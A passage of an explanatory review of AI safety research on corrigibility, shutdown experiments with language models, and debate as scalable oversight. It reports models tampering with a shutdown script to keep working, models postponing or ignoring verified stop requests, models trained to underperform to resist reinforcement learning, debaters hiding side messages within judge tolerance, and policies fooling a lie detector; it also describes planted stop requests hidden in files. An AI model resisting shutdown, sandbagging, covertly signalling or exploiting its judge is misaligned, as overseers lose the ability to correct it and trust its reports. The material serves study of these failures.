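Nayebi does relax the assumption that the components are exactly right. In the one-step version, the chance of a safety failure is at most

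*C* × (planning error + 4 × largest error in the learned utility),

where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights and is 7/3 in the example above. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 12%, although 0.01 is tiny compared with the 32 points that separate the best and worst possible totals. Wider gaps would lower the limit, provided the errors didn't grow with them.

The bound uses the largest error in any possible history, but ordinary tests mostly measure typical errors. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine learning task of data coverage and generalization. That description is fair, but the proxies of Gao and colleagues failed at the same task once a policy optimized against them.

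### Whether corrigibility can do without values

Much of the appeal of corrigibility is that developers might be able to specify it without first working out what people value. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong argues that strong corrigibility can't avoid that problem.

In Armstrong's example, an aging billionaire asks a valet for the family photo albums to help decide how to divide an estate among several grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look at everything, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection sounds fair. But suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows that flattery matters too and that a little coaxing would get the billionaire to admit it. Then it isn't clear whether the valet should coax, or which photos to choose. If the billionaire instead wants to learn what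 makes a charity good, almost any lesson will shape the values behind the final choice.

Manipulation and explanation are hard to tell apart because they use the same methods. Anyone explaining something complicated simplifies it, leaves things out and emphasizes what will help the listener. A skilled manipulator does all of this too, and may say only true things. Armstrong concluded that the difference lies in what the listener ends up believing and valuing, and judging that requires some idea of what they ought to believe and value. Banning lies and threats wouldn't be enough if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Such bans could still make a weaker kind of corrigibility useful while researchers work on something better.

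Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for deception for a related reason. An AI that still has an incentive to mislead its programmers will search for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Christiano replied to Armstrong that one can judge an AI by what it is trying to do. If somebody asks an AI what its aim is in a conversation and it admits that it is trying to change their mind, they can tell it to stop. An AI that wanted to continue would have to lie, and further questions would force it to tell increasingly elaborate lies. The distinction between a corrigible AI and one that lies in this way is fairly sharp.

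Another commenter described an AI that would pass this test and still do harm. It openly offers to discuss moral philosophy, but its understanding is biased, and its efforts to be clear make its arguments very persuasive. Christiano agreed this could happen but considered it a separate, lower-priority problem. Armstrong pointed out that the valet could truthfully answer that the aim was to help the billionaire write the will as well as possible.

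Some researchers would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In their view, the five conditions are aspects of one disposition, and designing them separately is like growing an animal's organs one by one and stitching them together. The AI would need a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disturbing them, but it could learn this itself, so developers wouldn't have to supply a theory of values in advance.

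One attempt to formalize manipulation measures how far the AI's actions move a person's values from where they would be if it did nothing. Its proponent calls it inadequate. This measure would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone whose mind it might change, and from protecting people against manipulation by others. Comparing values over one short step at a time reduces the second problem. The fallback is to train the AI on uncontroversial examples of manipulation in familiar situations and make it passive in all other situations.

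This reply is reasonable, but it shifts the problem of values to whether the AI learns the right idea of undue influence. Developers can probably specify stopping on request without an account of values, but they probably can't specify a ban on manipulating the person who might make the request without one. Thornley's proposal partly avoids this problem. A neutral agent won't give anything up to influence the button by any means, so nobody has to define which means are manipulative. The agent may still manipulate people for other reasons, such as to get more paperclips before shutdown.

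### Telling language models to stop

Language models have no written utility function, and a request to stop usually reaches them as text, along with everything else they read. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the script and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

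Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the user prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues note that, oddly, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user prompt.

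In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the remaining resistance in three models by explaining that complying meant continuing to request problems. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that, so confusion about the instructions is a better explanation for much of the behavior.

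A later paper, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), inserts requests to stop into recordings of agents at work. The recordings come from three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). There are 63,000 tests, covering 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six kinds of request, ten points in each recording and seven models. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a cryptographic signature showing that the request came from a trusted operator.

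The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, failed in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Four of the seven models never failed on the developers' sessions in SWE-chat.

In 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model checked the signature, found it valid and carried on anyway. In one test, the model Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed shutdown because it had a finished fix that it hadn't submitted. In another, it treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, although the warning ended with an order to stop. Some failures weren't resistance, since in 18.5% of those that Biyani and colleagues classified in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" command.

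Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Their scores averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts from real use, so their results are probably the most realistic.

### When nobody can verify the request

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues had run a smaller version of the benchmark tests in which the request was plain text from an unidentified source. They also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the models read while working on Terminal-Bench tasks. For these planted requests, stopping is the failure, because anybody who can edit a file could otherwise halt the agent. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

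| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no way to verify | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

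Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed with verification but failed almost a quarter of the time without it. It looks much less safe than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second column alone, but Gemini also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

If a genuine request and a fake one look identical, a model that stops with probability *s* ignores a share 1 − *s* of the genuine requests and obeys a share *s* of the fakes. The two failure rates add up to 100%, so training can lower one only by raising the other. The models did better than this, presumably because a request buried in a data file looks different from one delivered directly. A signature lets a model tell the two kinds of request apart, so it can in principle get both right.

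A model's behavior depends a good deal on whether it can identify who is asking, and the theory leaves this out. Soares and colleagues' AI knows for certain whether somebody has pressed the button, and Nayebi's receives a clear answer. If the signal is uncertain, the designer also has to decide how confident the AI should be before it stops, which depends on how bad it would be to stop wrongly or to fail to stop.

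The signature may not be responsible for the whole improvement, because the study doesn't separate the effect of verifying a request from the effect of being told that a trusted operator exists. The models in the main tests knew in advance who their trusted operator was, and each request came with a reminder that they could verify it. Even then, suspicion was the most common reason they gave for failing to stop on Terminal-Bench, and few of the suspicious models used the check. The planted requests all used one wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer, which was also the wording the models were most willing to obey when it came directly. Other wordings might have stopped fewer models.

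### Before and after the button press

Most of the theoretical difficulties concern what an AI does before anyone presses the button. ShutdownMod tests what the AI does afterward, which falls under the first of the five conditions, the easiest to satisfy in theory. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. Low failure rates are therefore no evidence against Thornley's theorems, and high ones wouldn't confirm them.

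Schlatter and colleagues' experiment bears more on the second condition, because the models could tamper with the shutdown script. The first results look like what Thornley's theorem predicts for an agent that prefers to finish its task. The effect of clearer instructions favors Thorstad's view that an explicit request can change what an agent prefers to do. Cullen and colleagues ran the closest test of the theory, in which models could give something up to change when they were shut down.

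None of these experiments tests whether a model would provoke its own shutdown or build other agents that ignore shutdown commands. Most also use goals that the experimenters supplied in the prompt. A model that acquired its own goal in training might resist more, and Biyani and colleagues propose running their tests on models trained to have such goals. To test prevention, they suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it before any request arrives.

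## Debate proofs that assume a reliable judge and optimal debaters

A shutdown button helps only if someone can tell when the system should stop. If an AI writes a research plan that its supervisors can't understand, they won't know when to press the button, and they can't reward the AI correctly during training either. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a second AI to point out flaws in the first one's answer.

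In a debate, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses, so Alice can't switch her answer to Hawaii.

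Developers train both systems to win, and afterward they can use the opening answers and skip the debate. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy because, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left the question of where this is true to experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support. It found that language models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although arguing the other side could make their arguments more elaborate.

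### How one small check can settle a huge question

Suppose the question is how many numbers from 1 to 16 are prime. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all 16. The right answer is 6, but Alice claims 7.

1. Alice has to split the claim into two halves. She says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The judge confirms that these add up to 7. Because the total is false, at least one half must be false, and Bob picks 9 to 16, which contains only 2.
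2. Alice says there is 1 prime from 9 to 12 and there are 2 from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16.
3. Alice says there is 1 prime in each half of that range. Bob picks 15 to 16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob picks 15, the judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the lie elsewhere, but a false total always leaves a false half for Bob to pick. If she had answered 6 and split it honestly, Bob would have had nothing to attack. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the numbers up to 2³⁰⁰, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, takes 300 rounds and still ends with the judge checking one number.

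Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both debaters play optimally, a judge whose work grows only polynomially with the length of the question can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, even if solving them takes an astronomically long time. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. This path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only because each debater would have taken a better path if one existed.

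The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate. For about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob chose, and 3 for its output and two inputs.

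Using such a proof to justify trust in a trained AI requires three assumptions:

1. The judge is right about the small steps.
2. The debaters can find the flaw in a false argument.
3. Training produces debaters that play optimally, or nearly so.

The original paper discussed the first and third assumptions at some length. People may accept a conclusion because they already believe it. Training might also cycle, with both debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing to an opponent that starts lying again. The second assumption came from the paper's mathematical model, in which the debaters had unlimited computing power.

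### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

The assumption of optimal debaters failed when people tried debating. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which human debaters argued physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Factoring gives a simple example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test, such as Miller's, shows that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number *X* and splits her claim into two, that no factor is below *X* and that none is above it. Bob knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he would reach a factor in about 1,024 rounds and could break the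 encryption that relies on such numbers. Since he has to guess, the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge sides with Alice.

The judge can't reject every argument in which Bob says he suspects a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about an honest argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find no error if the argument is sound, but also has a 90% chance of finding none if exactly one step is wrong.

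Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would be a problem, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. The physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the opponent has let several false subclaims pass, and almost anything follows from them. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two examples, less than half of the argument took about 30 subclaims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single subclaim to side with the honest debater.

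The theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power is still correct, but the method that worked under that assumption can fail when their computing power is limited. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for somebody to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contained many flaws. Most later protocols try to make one of these conditions precise.

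### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) took the first route. Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, instead of breaking a claim into parts for Bob to choose from. Bob reads all of it and names a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. Because Bob can find the flaw by reading, an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

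The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a human judging a long legal contract would look at only a small, fixed number of passages. The new condition is that the argument must exist in a form that people could check given enough patience, and must be short enough for an AI to write down. This excludes anything an AI knows through intuition but can't spell out. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately.

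A second version allows for judges who disagree. If Alice says that 75% of people would find a certain study flawed, and Bob objects, the researchers poll people to see whether the figure is about right. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem requires that if every probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the final probability shifts by at most *K* points. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² and not with the length of the argument. But even with *K* = 1, settling one disputed step in the published protocol takes about 20 million judgments. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and a practical version would need far fewer.

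### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Two years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to arguments too large to write out. Alice, the prover, again splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims, and doesn't have to say which subclaim is false. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and she earns a reward only if she correctly predicts whether it is too high or too low.

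Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he rejects the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't exploit the hidden flaw, because she doesn't know of any subclaim for which 99% is the wrong probability.

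An honest Alice comes out ahead because Bob can't stay wrong without eventually being caught. If he starts with a false probability, he must either move toward the truth later, which makes his answers inconsistent, or stay wrong until the judge checks the last subclaim. The rewards grow each round, so Alice's gain from catching him outweighs her earlier losses.

This requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, because an opponent would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies (a sixth of all studies) to reverse the majority. An argument whose 100 subclaims must all be true has ρ = 100, because a single error changes the conclusion.

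To see why stability matters, suppose Alice's 100 subclaims are all true and Bob gives the same answer as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 1 percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice gains very little by correcting him. Setting the rewards for ρ = 100 would cover this case in principle, but Alice's guaranteed reward would then shrink by a factor of 100 with each level of the argument, soon leaving almost no reward to train on.

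Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol is safe without stability but needs it to be useful. If all the arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, because it rejects those arguments along with the obfuscated ones. This is better than accepting both, but Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell the two apart, and nobody has solved that problem for unstable arguments.

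The guarantee has other limits. Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim, and Bob must be able to draw on abilities like hers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, *q*, because it contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion when *q* is ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because the procedure requires knowing the right answers.

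The first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are coauthors of the July 2026 version.

### Catching lies at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which those three also worked on, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there. He can calculate the probabilities for that choice from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need any idea where the lie is.

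How well this works depends on how many lies a false conclusion requires:

| Alice's argument | Fewest lies if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random pick finds a lie | Average number of debates to catch a lie through five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 subclaims are true | 1 | 1% | 10 billion |
| Of 99 papers, 50 support the claim, so most do | 1 | 2% | About 310 million |
| Of 99 papers, 66 support the claim, so most do | 17 | 26% | About 880 |

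Bob can reject the first two arguments as too sensitive. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural, since people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and fails if any one is wrong. That seems right for a review of the scientific literature. It is less convincing for a mathematical proof or a piece of software, where a single error is often decisive, though computer-checked proofs may cover some of those cases.

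Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can query the judgment but uses no other information about it. Every earlier debate theorem had treated human judgment this way. To improve substantially on this result, theorists will have to assume something about how human judgments relate to each other.

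Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, questioned the need for a second debater. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and they doubted that either is realistic. In their protocols, a single AI proves its answer to a checker. In one protocol, the checker verifies a random sample of the human judgments, which works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of them. Another needs only one query but requires the judgments to follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic pattern. Nobody has shown that human judgment follows such a pattern, though Chen and colleagues note that any database can be converted into that form.

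Their first condition is very close to stability. Researchers who made different assumptions about the debaters reached much the same requirement for the argument, which makes it more likely that the requirement comes from the problem rather than from one protocol.

### A safety case with gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out at the UK AI Security Institute what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. It works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data center. The case makes four claims:

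1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game nearly optimally.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

To support the second claim, the developers imagine a process that follows every branch of every argument and asks a judge about each end point. This process would take far too many steps to run, but debate is supposed to reach the same answers. The developers then have to show that debate matches the process apart from small errors, though obfuscated arguments could prevent that match. They also have to show that the process gives the right answers even with those errors, which requires stability and good judges.

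Buhl and colleagues list some ways the process itself could fail. A researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may be correct but impossible to defend step by step. A debater could also use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense elsewhere. Some protocols catch this by questioning separate copies of the debater, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

They don't consider the case strong with current techniques. Its purpose is to turn the gaps into separate research tasks, including better protocols, better human judgments, and ways to ensure training explores enough. Pfau (2025) explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that if each gap becomes a precise theoretical question or a clean test, many groups can work on the gaps in parallel.

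### What researchers have tested since

The work on obfuscated arguments has made the most progress, producing a corrected theorem and then a better protocol for stable arguments. No one yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that turning their protocol into a practical training method is still an open problem.

Training may fail to reach optimal play because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) taught models to underperform on particular tasks and found that they could resist later reinforcement learning on those tasks while still doing well on related ones. Since the researchers trained the models to resist, this shows that the assumption of optimal debaters can fail, but not that it usually does.

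Other experiments have trained models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) added a critic to reinforcement learning from AI feedback and found that the policy exploited its judge less than in ordinary training. But the critic had no assigned side to argue, unlike the debaters in the theorems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that in another experiment, debaters trained against a weaker model also learned to exploit it. Neither experiment establishes that training reaches optimal play.

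The judge's reliability is harder to establish. The proofs define the correct answer as whatever the full process would yield from the human judgments it receives. If people share a bias, the debate reproduces it without violating any theorem. Armstrong's warning about assuming that values are already defined applies here too. Researchers have run trials with human and model judges, but they can verify the verdicts only on questions with known answers, and people may make different mistakes on other questions.

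Honest answers may also not be enough for safety. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments and can choose among them for other purposes. In the 2023 protocol, for instance, the judge accepts probability estimates that are slightly off, so Alice can adjust each estimate within that tolerance to convey something unrelated to the question. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist across rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't rule out others.

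### Whether the assumptions come apart

Researchers can work on some of these tasks separately. The proof that random checks catch lies in stable arguments doesn't depend on how developers train the debaters, and experimenters can study exploration hacking without running a debate.

Combining the answers is harder. Buhl and colleagues note that a guarantee of thorough exploration is much more useful if the reward is correct. If the judge has a bias, an AI that explores thoroughly is more likely to find arguments that exploit it, so solving the exploration problem first could make the system less honest. The theory of second best describes the same kind of interaction.

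The judge's accuracy also depends on the debaters. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small steps in a test. A dishonest Alice who knows the judge's weaknesses can try to build her argument so that its false steps fall in the other 1%. Some of the policies that Cundy and Gleave trained got past their lie detector in a similar way. Tests on ordinary arguments can show that a judge is too unreliable for debate, but researchers would need to test it against debaters trained hard to fool it to show that it is reliable enough.

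## Debate experiments that use hidden text in place of greater expertise

Testing whether people can judge debates between AIs much more capable than themselves requires such AIs and questions whose answers somebody can check. No suitable AIs existed when the first experiments began, so researchers gave the judges less information than the debaters. In the standard design, two debaters read a story that the judge can't see, and the judge uses their debate to decide which of two answers to a question about it is right. The debaters' extra information stands in for greater expertise, much as a gold reward model stands in for a human rater.

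### Non-experts in charge, experts to check

The design adapts sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Sandwiching uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check how well they did. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version in which people simply chatted with an unreliable language model. These participants did substantially better than the model alone or people working without it.

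Debate experiments can easily create a gap in knowledge between debaters and judge by letting only the debaters read a text. Most use QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, many of them old science fiction. Because the stories are invented, the judge can't already know the answer, and anyone with time to read the story can serve as the expert.

The hidden-text design leaves out three things that would matter with a much more capable AI. First, the debaters know more than the judge but don't need to reason any better, so the judge can probably follow any argument they make. Second, in most of the experiments, the debaters haven't been trained to win. Third, the judges rarely have an opinion to overcome. In the best-known study with human debaters, judges began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

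### From no benefit to 88%

The first two studies let judges see the story only briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick excerpts that supported them. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with each story to choose an answer. Seeing the excerpts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

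*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, because the writers in the earlier experiment could not respond to each other. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy, had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counterarguments too. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

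In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judges. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

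The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the adviser, and debate then had no advantage. GPT-4 was bad at both jobs. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when human advisers argued for the wrong answer. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

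Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced much better debates with language models. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and another model call picked the most persuasive one. The human judges had practiced for weeks, and the researchers had kept the best 21 of 30 by comparing their verdicts and explanations, without using the correct answers.

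| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

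Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of varying skill. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if that debater was better at winning. When the judge heard from an adviser instead, its accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. This is the most encouraging result from the hidden-text design, because it suggests that training AIs to win debates would also make the verdicts more accurate. However, developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may make them weak advocates for falsehoods.

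Accuracy alone makes the human results look a little better than they were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. One who is 95% sure scores −0.07 if right but −4.3 if wrong. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so judges in the consultancies would have scored better by declining to form an opinion. This matters if the verdicts are to be a training signal, because a confident wrong verdict rewards a false answer as strongly as a right one rewards the truth.

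The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments could search the story themselves, so the debaters had less to tell them. The later studies hid the story completely, so judges could learn about it only from the debate. This difference in access probably explains most of why the early experiments failed and the later ones succeeded, though the later studies also had more skillful debaters and longer exchanges.

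### Quotations that nobody can fake

In both later experiments, software checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones, so the judge had some evidence that no debater could invent. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

They measured how much this support matters, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and rose above the normal level when they could only quote, because arguments gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people, who did best with excerpts and no arguments. A good part of the benefit of the hidden-text design therefore comes from showing the judge pieces of the story.

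Judges still need an opposing debater to bring out the right passages. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with two human debaters than with a single human adviser, even though the debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to reveal that evidence. This advantage should carry over to any dispute that a short piece of checkable evidence can settle.

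Many disputes are about what a passage means, so quoting it doesn't settle them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is traveling. One side argues that the family are missionaries and quotes a character who looks forward to having "all the babies we want" as proof. The other replies that the remark is only about having children. Software can confirm that the character said it, but the judge has to decide whether it shows that the family are missionaries.

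Khan and colleagues also protected their model judges from two biases. The judges favored longer arguments, so the researchers discarded any argument outside 70 to 150 words. The judges also favored answers in certain positions, so each one judged every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped. These controls are sensible for measuring whether debate can work, but they also remove weaknesses that a debater trained to win would try to exploit.

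### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gains depended on hidden text. It used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included math problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, debaters and judges had the same information. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models judged, three of them weaker than the debaters.

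When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than without help, although giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did better on their own.

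The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge had the information it needed but couldn't use it. Hidden-text experiments rarely produce this failure, because the decisive passage is usually easy to understand once a debater quotes it.

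Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline. In consultancy, the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its answer, it was right on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article, and a judge who always agreed with it would be right just as often. In cases where the adviser argued for its own choice, judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

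Newer models have made it possible to test a real gap in skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The proposer gives an answer and defends it, and the critic decides whether to agree and argues its case. The judge sees everything and rules on whether the answer is correct. The baseline is the same proposer without a critic. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.

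| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
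| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

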